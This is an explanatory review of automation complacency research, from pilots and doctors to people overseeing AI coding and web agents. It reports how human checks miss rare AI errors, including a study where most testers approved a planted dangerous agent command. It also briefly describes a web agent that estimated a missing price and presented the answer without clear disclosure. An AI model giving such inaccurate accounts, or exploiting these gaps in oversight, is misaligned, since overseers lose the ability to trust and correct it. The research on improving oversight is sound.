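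A theory by Smallwood and colleagues suggests how a brief lapse in attention could have lasting effects. Someone whose mind wanders takes in less and so understands the situation less well. Later events then make less sense and hold the person's attention less well, which makes further wandering more likely. A pilot who returns to the instruments after half a minute may see every needle clearly but not understand what the readings mean together.

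### Watching instead of choosing

The pilot in that example can see the readings but has lost situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris (1995) argued that this loss comes from the supervisor's passive role. To choose an action, a person has to work out what is going on, compare the options and predict their effects. Someone who only monitors an automated system can skip these steps. In their experiment, people who had only supervised the system responded more slowly after it failed. Such a person may be alert, well trained and looking at the right display, but still has to work out what is happening before acting.

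Studies of air traffic controllers provide similar evidence. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Endsley and Rodgers found that controllers were poor at detecting conflicts when they passively watched recordings of traffic. Willems and Truitt found that controllers who were only monitoring answered questions about the traffic more slowly, and recalled less of it as traffic grew heavier. But controllers watching a recording know they can't affect the aircraft, so they may have tried less hard.

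Other evidence goes against the theory. The nuclear crews' measured awareness rose as more of their procedure was automated, though the measure was poor. The 2014 meta-analysis found a modest average loss of awareness, an estimate based partly on people's errors. Such errors are weak evidence that lost awareness causes missed failures, because the explanation is circular if the missed failure is the only sign that awareness was lost.

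Poor displays can also leave people confused about what a machine is doing. Before a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots set the descent in the wrong units, and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. The selection button showed which unit was in use, but the display did not. Pilots who had chosen every action themselves could have made the same mistake with that display, so passive monitoring does not explain all such confusion.

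### Success makes people check less

All the processes described so far can occur within a single shift, but overseers also learn from working with the same machine day after day. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review included a model of how this learning could reinforce itself.

In their model, people's readiness to rely on a machine depends on their attitudes and on how the machine has behaved. When they are busy, this readiness leads them to check the underlying information less often, or to look at it without taking it in. They then know less about the state of the system, but this has no visible consequence while the machine works. Because checking less did no harm, they are readier to rely on the machine next time. If they notice a failure, they can come to trust the machine less and check it more.

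An example shows why the correction may rarely come. Suppose a doctor checks half of a program's diagnoses, chosen at random, and a check always reveals a mistake if there is one. If the program is wrong once in 100 cases, the doctor will notice about five mistakes in 1,000 cases. Suppose the program then improves to one mistake in 1,000, and the doctor starts checking only one case in ten. Over the next 1,000 cases, the doctor will notice an average of 0.1 mistakes, and there is about a 90% chance that the doctor will notice none and the program will seem never to fail.

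The laboratory evidence that reliance builds up gradually is mixed. In the gauge experiment, the people whose automation had constant reliability fell behind the others within about 20 minutes, which fits the model. But in the second life-support experiment, students were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. If success steadily increased reliance, the longer run should have made some difference, unless most of the effect had already occurred by the fifth diagnosis.

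Studies of drivers cover longer periods. *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), followed 20 volunteers who each drove one of two cars. Both cars could control their speed and their distance from the car ahead, and one could also keep itself in its lane, using a system called Pilot Assist. The researchers recorded how often drivers took their hands off the wheel, used a phone, or operated the car's electronics.

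At first, drivers did these things about equally often with and without the automation. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to do them with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to the institute's summary, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The increase was smaller with speed control alone. Only some of the 20 volunteers had Pilot Assist, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

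*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) found less reason to blame automation. The researchers tested drivers who had never used such systems, lent them a car for six to eight weeks of commuting, and tested them again. In the first test, drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with the automation than without it. By the second, on the simpler of two stretches of highway, their attention with the automation had declined, although brain recordings showed no decline.

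Cameras in the cars showed that drivers did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed. The increase did not depend significantly on whether the automation was on, so drivers may have become more relaxed about the car or the cameras, not only the automation. They also used the automation less when driving was more demanding, which suggests that they were not relying on it blindly, though it doesn't show whether they would have caught a sudden failure on an easy road.

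If growing trust makes people check less, those who say they trust a machine more should monitor it less. Bailey and Scerbo found this relationship, but other evidence for it is weak. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes, and then how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations when they were busy. People's general readiness to trust machines did not predict their answers, but their attitudes to monitoring did. The correlation between valuing monitoring and expecting to neglect it was −.42.

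That correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the answers, and even this may exaggerate how well attitudes predict behaviour, because the participants did no actual monitoring. They answered questions about monitoring in general and then in particular cases, so anyone who wanted to be consistent would give similar answers.

A weak link between trust and monitoring makes sense, because a busy pilot may neglect the gauges without trusting the automation. Conversely, the drivers in Strayer's study said they trusted the automation but kept monitoring it in case they had to take over. Asking people how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor way to find out whether they would notice its failures.

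### Skills fade without practice

The causes described so far could affect an overseer who still has all the skills the job requires. People who rarely do a task by hand may also lose the ability to do it over months or years. An out-of-practice doctor with no other work to do and no trust in the computer may examine an image carefully and still miss the tumour.

Casner and colleagues (2014) found in simulator tests that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that flying by hand requires. Detection is likely to suffer as a result, because it depends more on thinking than on manual control. In a study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, recent practice predicted how well they flew a precise approach by hand better than total flying experience did. Long experience may therefore not make up for a lack of practice in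 the past few weeks, although the result may also reflect better pilots choosing to fly by hand more often.

The study closest to an overseer's problem comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, some in the three months before it arrived and some in the three months after.

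They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This rate is not the share of adenomas that doctors found, because many patients have none and nobody knows how many the doctors missed. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, the share of patients with adenomas in whom doctors found at least one fell by about a fifth after the AI arrived.

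The true change could be considerably smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced.

Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patient mix, or other conditions. Three months is also a short time for trained doctors to lose much skill. They may instead have become used to the AI marking polyps on the screen, and searched less actively when it was off. Doctors could probably correct that habit faster than they could regain lost skill.

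A study by Okumura and colleagues points in the opposite direction. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls its results a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. Such a tool could plausibly teach doctors as well as replace their effort. A doctor who sees the computer mark a flat, pale polyp may recognise the next one unaided, provided they study the marked polyps and keep searching for others.

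In the Polish study, the doctors knew that the AI was off, so the drop reflects how well people work without an aid, not whether they notice when a working aid has missed something. But a doctor who finds fewer polyps alone will probably also find fewer of the ones the aid misses.

### A better checker can leave people less skilled

An organisation can also let skills fade deliberately, because maintaining them costs money. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors, such as software faults. The organisation decides each period how much practice and training to pay for. Skill decays without them, and new skill takes time to develop.

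The chance of detecting an error depends on the total evidence available. With the numbers Gan and Gan chose for their illustration, it is

detection = Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Here Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability. The 0.25 is what people without special training can contribute, and the 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%. When the checker isn't working, its term is zero.

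The formula shows why a better checker makes extra skill seem less worth paying for. Suppose an organisation has a skill level of 0.48 and considers adding one more unit. If its checker contributes 2.25, the extra skill raises detection by about 10 percentage points, from 53% to 64%. If the checker contributes 16, detection is above 99% without the extra skill, which adds only about 0.2 points. The extra unit would still be valuable if the checker broke down, but a cost-conscious organisation weights that benefit by how often breakdowns happen.

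Gan and Gan calculated how much skill would remain in organisations with different checkers after a long period without a breakdown, and what would happen when the checker then failed.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
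| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker keeps no routine practice. When the checker fails, its staff do little better than people with no special training, who would detect 12.6% of errors. The organisation foresees this loss of skill and bears the full cost of every undetected error, but still finds it cheaper to let most of the skill go. The loss therefore occurs in the model without anyone being complacent.

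The organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors overall. It misses 8.8% across working periods and breakdowns combined, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During breakdowns, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The organisation with the strongest checker is worse off overall only if errors during breakdowns are much more frequent or more harmful than other errors, as they might be if the event that disables the checker also introduces faults.

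These figures come from assumptions about costs and decay, not from workplace measurements. The central assumption is that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working. Some tools make skill more useful, for example by producing results that only an expert can interpret. Cheap and effective training could also preserve skill without routine practice. The model predicts that better tools can erode expertise even when everyone acts sensibly, not that they always do.

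The recovery in the last row of the table also depends on the organisation knowing that its checker has failed. If the checker kept approving work without detecting errors, the organisation would have no reason to start training its staff, and they would remain as unskilled as when the failure began.

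## Is it a mistake to check a reliable system less?

The organisation in Gan and Gan's model let its staff lose their skills because keeping them in practice cost more than it saved. Checking also takes attention away from other tasks. A pilot looking at the engine gauges is not looking at the runway, so checking a reliable system less may be the right thing to do. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often that operator should have looked. They also objected that calling operators complacent blames them, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

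### How often should an overseer look?

If engine faults do their damage within 40 seconds, a pilot who checks the gauges once a minute misses a third of the faults. That pilot may still be monitoring as well as anyone could, if flying the aircraft leaves no time for more checks. In 2003 Moray called monitors complacent if they checked less often than the best rate, sceptical if they checked more often, and "eutectic" if they matched it.

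How often a pilot should check an automated system normally depends on how reliable it is. A check takes the same time however reliable the system is, but it is useful only if there is a failure to find. If failures become ten times rarer, each check is a tenth as useful, while the flying tasks it interrupts matter as much as before. A sensible pilot will therefore check less often, unless checking takes almost no time or attention away from those tasks.

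In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated a best checking rate for the gauge experiment and compared it with where people looked. They had repeated the 1993 design with 24 people and an eye tracker. In their version, people whose automation was always 87.5% reliable caught fewer failures than every other group, including those whose automation was always 56.25% reliable.

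To find the best rate, they measured how performance on each task depended on how often a person looked at it. For the joystick and fuel tasks, people looked at that part of the screen in time with a metronome. The cost of a task was the share of failures missed, the share of time the aircraft was off target, or the share of time the fuel was out of range. They then looked for the rates that made the total cost smallest:

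total cost = gauge cost(x) + joystick cost(y) + fuel cost(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1

Here x, y and z are looks per second at each task, and the limit comes from assuming that a person can look at one thing per second. The best plan was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the joystick target every 1.5 seconds and the fuel tanks every 8.5 seconds. This plan was almost the same for both levels of reliability.

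That similarity follows largely from how they scored the gauges. They penalized the share of failures missed, so missing both failures in ten minutes with the reliable routine counted as much as missing all seven with the unreliable one. If each missed failure had counted equally, the reliable routine would have deserved less attention. The difference might have been small in this simulation, because a person who checked each task at the best rate could do all three almost perfectly. An optimal monitor would therefore have missed very few failures, so Moray's argument does little to excuse these participants.

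People with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges significantly less often than was optimal. The shortfall grew over the first half hour and then shrank, and by the eighth ten-minute block they were looking about as often as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow as people spend longer with reliable automation. But by Moray's definition, these people were complacent at first but not later.

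Their detection rate stayed low even after they started looking more often. Looking too rarely can't explain those later misses, but the participants might have looked without taking in the reading, as some of the life-support students did.

The experiment also suggests that people may not keep looking at a reliable routine because they seldom find a failure. At the best rate, a person looks at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes and finds seven failures if the routine is unreliable, but only two if it is reliable. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that people might keep watching less reliable automation because it rewards them more often. They also doubted that the gauges needed automating, since people who looked often enough could catch nearly every fault by hand.

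### Is complacency a folk model?

Moray and Inagaki wanted a stricter test for complacency, but Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) questioned the concept itself in *Human factors and folk models*. They used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation, and made three criticisms of such models.

One charge is that a folk model swaps one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. Saying that a pilot missed the needle through complacency explains nothing if the missed needle is the only sign of complacency. Folk models also cannot be falsified, because if every missed failure counts as complacency, no observation could show that the pilot was not complacent. Finally, people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus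 less on inferred states of mind and more on how people perform.

Accident investigation offers an example of the third problem. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of cases, more than any other factor, according to Aerossurance. In one near miss, a team walked back along an open line after lunch because they had done so safely that morning. They weren't monitoring any automation, so experiments on gauges do little to explain why they took the risk. Aerossurance warned that complacency might have been a convenient label in some of these cases.

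Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust, three other concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had criticised. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, that the three are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be proved false. Their defence did not cover complacency, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not settle whether complacency is a useful concept.

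The dispute continues. De Winter and Eisma cited the 2004 critique in an article on the decline of the field, and Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) answered in *Human factors and ergonomics* that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" it. They cited a meta-analysis by Endsley in which 89% of the studies that measured situation awareness objectively found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of .46. Bakdash and colleagues had concluded from another meta-analysis that situation awareness and performance were not well correlated. A correlation of .46 accounts for only about 21% of the variation in performance.

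Defining complacency as looking less often than a stated rate answers the first two charges. Researchers can measure where people look, and a claim of complacency can turn out to be false, as it did for the later part of Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment. The charge of overgeneralising is harder to answer, because few accident investigators know how often the crew looked at a display or how often the crew should have looked.

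### When should an overseer raise the alarm?

Someone who checks everything an automated system does must still decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a doctor rereads scans that a program has marked as clear, a few of which show tumours it missed. Some healthy tissue looks suspicious and some tumours look harmless, so the doctor will make mistakes however carefully they look.

Signal detection theory describes the best possible decisions in this situation. Each scan gives the doctor an impression of a certain strength. For healthy scans these impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for scans with tumours they follow the same curve moved up by an amount called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The larger d′ is, the easier it is to tell the two apart. The doctor reports a tumour whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. An ideal observer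 picks the threshold that makes the total cost of mistakes as small as possible:

best threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β = (healthy scans ÷ scans with tumours) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The detection rate is then Φ(d′ − threshold), where Φ again turns a score on the bell curve into a probability. The results below are for d′ = 2.

| Share of scans with a tumour | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
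|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Equal | Equal | Equal | 100 times |
| Best detection rate | 84% | 46% | 10% | 84% |
| Tumours missed per 10,000 scans | 793 | 539 | 90 | 16 |
| False alarms per 10,000 scans | 793 | 161 | 5 | 1,583 |

As tumours become rarer, the detection rate at the best threshold falls from 84% to 10%, although the doctor is no more tired and can tell tumours from healthy tissue just as well as before. The rate falls because a borderline impression is now much more likely to come from healthy tissue. If the doctor kept the original threshold when one scan in a hundred had a tumour, each additional tumour found would come with about 21 additional false alarms. That would be worthwhile if missing a tumour were 100 times worse than a false alarm, but not if the two mistakes were equally bad.

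People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

This drop is smaller than would be best, according to the theory, if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. An ideal observer who caught 93% of targets at the highest frequency would catch 77% at one in ten and 47% at one in a hundred, whereas Wolfe's participants caught 84% and 70%. They may have considered a miss worse than a false alarm, or adjusted too little to the rarity of the targets. The comparison is rough because the theory assumes that people take in the whole image before they decide, but when targets were rare, participants often gave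 up before they had searched for as long as it usually took to find one.

Missing a larger share of rare failures therefore does not by itself show that an overseer is behaving badly. That judgement also depends on how easy the failures were to recognise and how serious the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm are.

### When do more failures get through?

The number of tumours missed in the table falls from 793 to 90 even as the detection rate collapses. The airline's better routine had a similar effect, because the pilot's miss rate grew by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrank. In general, if the failure rate falls from f to f/k and the overseer's miss rate changes from m to m′, more failures get through only if

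(f/k) × m′ > f × m, or equivalently m′/m > k

Suppose the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, so k is 10, and the overseer then catches 30% of failures. The effect depends on what share of failures the overseer caught before.

| | Overseer used to catch 95% | Overseer used to catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the miss rate | 5% to 70% (14-fold) | 20% to 70% (3.5-fold) |
| Undetected failures per 10,000 cases, before | 50 | 200 |
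| Undetected failures per 10,000 cases, after | 70 | 70 |

Nobody can miss more than 100% of failures, so an overseer who already misses at least 10% can increase their miss rate at most tenfold. If failures become ten times rarer, that overseer can't let more through than before, even by ignoring the machine completely. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability missed about two-thirds of failures. If the failure rate had then fallen by more than a third, fewer failures would have got through, however little those people watched.

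People can also miss more failures when an organisation uses a machine more because it is more reliable. If a hospital switches to a program that fails a tenth as often but has it read 20 times as many scans, the number of failures doubles. If doctors also catch a smaller share of those failures, the number they miss more than doubles.

### Can better AI lead to worse decisions?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a better program leads a sensible person to make worse decisions. A recruiter must decide whether each job candidate is strong or weak. A program gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and strong candidates tend to score higher. The recruiter can accept the program's verdict without effort, or spend effort to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, so checking makes sense only when the chance that the program is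 wrong is greater than the effort required, measured on the same scale.

With Dell'Acqua's formulas, one can compare two programs in a case where half the candidates are strong and effort costs 0.1.

| | Program 75% accurate | Program 87.5% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the recruiter studies | 80% | 41% |
| Program's errors that the recruiter misses | 4% | 12.5% |
| Wrong decisions | 1.0% | 1.6% |
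| Value to the recruiter, after the cost of effort | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The better program makes half as many errors, but the recruiter misses three times the share of them, so more errors get through overall. In the model, accuracy is perfect with a useless program because the recruiter studies every application. Accuracy falls as the program improves and recovers only when the program is nearly perfect. The model also implies that people who underestimate the program make better decisions because they check it more.

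These results depend on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. This assumption makes the recruiter like the overseer who catches nearly everything, the case where the danger is greatest. Dell'Acqua acknowledged that effort is imperfect in practice. If effort is imperfect, accuracy could still dip as the program improved, but it would be higher with a perfect program than with a useless one.

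Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one about 85% accurate, or one that was almost always right. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised on the first 12 applications with feedback, and could earn a bonus for accuracy on the rest. The main results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

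| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The claim that better AI made recruiters' decisions less accurate rests on a small difference in the accuracy score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters scored about 0.2 points higher with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .06, or .05 with more controls). The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .52).

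The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about what they read.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done much better alone than with the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to about 74%. Collins also doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate. One group had read that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had read that its AI performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording could have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

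Recruiters followed the 75% AI about 53% of the time and the 85% AI about 74% of the time. Combined with the recruiters' accuracy, these rates imply that for every 100 applications, recruiters using the 75% AI overruled roughly 24 of its 25 errors, but also 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. Those using the 85% AI overruled only about 8 of its 15 errors, along with 18 of its 85 correct recommendations.

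By this estimate, recruiters accepted the AI's errors in about seven in 100 applications with the better AI, compared with one in 100 with the less accurate one. Dell'Acqua predicted this pattern. The estimate is rough because the AIs' accuracy figures are approximate, and it seems doubtful that people who were right only 72% of the time alone could spot almost every error. But even with the 85% AI, recruiters made most of their wrong decisions by overruling good advice, not by accepting bad advice. They overruled even the near-perfect AI about 15% of the time, despite knowing that it was right in more than 99% of cases.

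### How unreliable can an aid be?

Even if a less accurate AI keeps people alert, designers have little room to reduce accuracy on purpose. In Wickens and Dixon's 2007 meta-analysis, aids stopped helping below about 70% reliability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put the limit at 70–75%. Dell'Acqua's less accurate AI was therefore already close to that limit.

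The limit can't be the same for every task. A 70% reliable aid may help recruiters who are right 60% of the time, but it is of little use to radar monitors who catch 90% of conflicts by themselves. The number of possible answers also matters. An aid that is right half the time is useless for a yes-or-no question but very informative for picking the faulty part out of a hundred.

Ignoring advice takes effort, so an aid can make people perform worse even though they could in principle ignore it. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with no aid, an aid that was right 82% of the time, or one that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Students answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, and the 82% aid did not make them significantly faster.

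Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who answered incorrectly more than half the time when the good aid was wrong about a difficult shape. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But these students may have relied on the aid most, so the results could understate the harm its errors did.

### Who bears the cost of a missed failure?

Checking less can be sensible for the overseer but bad for others. In the example from Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter is better off with the more accurate program, because the effort saved by checking less matters more to the recruiter than the resulting loss of accuracy in the final decisions. The employer gets more wrong decisions and none of the saved effort, and some strong candidates miss out on an interview.

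The gap can be much larger when the harm is serious. Suppose missing a tumour does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the doctor finds the two equally unpleasant. If one scan in a hundred has a tumour, the threshold that suits the doctor best catches 10% of tumours. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the doctor's mistakes do about 9,000 units per 10,000 scans. A threshold based on the actual harm would reduce this to about 3,200.

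Using that threshold would be unpleasant, because only 84 of the doctor's roughly 1,670 alarms would be real. A hospital that criticised its doctors for false alarms would push them back towards the stricter threshold, and might later call them complacent for the tumours they missed. Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming the operator applies here, since the hospital set the incentives.

Even a doctor who weighs every harm correctly may miss slightly more tumours when the program improves. Suppose the share of passed scans that contain a tumour falls from 10% to 1%, and a miss is still 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With the old program, the ideal doctor is suspicious enough to miss only 14 tumours per 10,000 scans, but raises about 5,200 false alarms. With the new program, the doctor misses 16 tumours and raises about 1,600 false alarms. Total harm falls by about half, but the benefit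 goes to healthy patients who avoid a false alarm, and two more patients have a missed tumour.

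## Do people overseeing AI systems miss rare errors in the same way?

Many overseers now check the work of AI systems that write software, suggest diagnoses or search the web. This should be easier than watching engine gauges in one way, because an AI system usually produces something to inspect, whereas an automated routine that misses a fault gives the pilot no reason to look. But it is harder to spot an error in code, which can look sensible and still do the wrong thing, than to see that a gauge's needle is out of range.

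People often accept AI errors that they could have caught. It is much less clear whether they catch a smaller share when errors are rare, because in most of the experiments the AI is wrong a quarter of the time or more.

### One dangerous command

The largest study of a rare error comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a coding agent that does programming work by itself in many small steps. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how well people used these prompts to refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the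 text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, people were also less likely to catch the failure late in a session, though about half of the busy participants caught it. Some of the drop among Anthropic's testers may be because people who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

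The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so a tester could have read a command that deleted files, decided nothing there was worth protecting, and approved it. The vendor recorded approvals, so the 13.6% may understate how many people noticed. The study did not vary how reliable the agent was, so it cannot show whether a less reliable agent would have kept people more alert.

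Anthropic published the result in an article explaining why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. Poor human performance would strengthen the company's case, and the choice of testers, workspace and commands could have affected that performance. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warned that the automated check could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

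Anthropic also reported that its users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work, and took this as a sign that many click through by reflex. This is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands were unacceptable. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But a user may reject a plan because it is not what they had in mind, without finding an error.

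Users' settings are better evidence that people stop checking. About half of the people who run Claude Code from the command line had written rules that allow some commands to run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with those prompts bypassed.

Claude Code's prompts gave people a chance to check each command, which a silent failure does not, yet most testers still approved the dangerous one. People may stop treating a prompt as a reason to check when prompts appear dozens of times an hour and nearly always when nothing is wrong.

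### Checks that could not find the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what people do when they have time to inspect an agent's work. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, and the supplied tests passed. The participants knew these tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

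They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it, averaging 10.8 minutes per task when they had and 5.8 minutes when they had not.

Few of the 43 misses happened because people didn't check at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt step by step, and their counts for each kind of miss are as follows.

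| What the programmer did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this mistake. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

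People in the gauge experiments only had to look at the gauge, and the life-support students knew which readings to open. The programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong, and in more than half of the misses they never tried anything aimed at a particular requirement. Doing the same kind of checking more often would not have helped them. In five cases, however, people had the evidence in front of them and misread it, much like the life-support students who looked at the readings without noticing the problem.

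More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. Programmers who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the defects, compared with 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the study did not test rare failures. It shows that people can miss most silent errors even when they have good reason to expect them. The overall rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task.

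### More confidence without more accuracy

Agents that browse the web present a similar difficulty. They usually list the steps they took so users can retrace them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such lists work in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used an agent called Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The steps were all on the screen, but many participants found them long and repetitive.

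The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the steps. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of what the agent had done, and 65% when they saw a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach seemed reasonable, but a reasonable approach is poor evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

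For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
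| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported that the new interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Their averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The small gain in correct judgements came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original interface. People were faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The size of that increase in confidence is uncertain because there were only 11 such errors with each interface.

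Both groups of researchers found that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have overlooked an error. An organisation would therefore learn little about what its reviewers have missed by asking them how sure they are. The earlier finding that some pilots remembered cues that were never there also suggested this.

### Does a noticed failure keep people alert?

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible defect makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a single correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible defect.

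The contrast is fragile because only six people had a correct task in between. The published figures are also inconsistent. The reported rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 fixes, but these two groups account for only 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate is 18%, and the resulting gap between the groups is one that would arise by chance about one time in seven.

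Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure only made people more alert for a while, their performance should then have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance or harder tasks may explain part of the drop.

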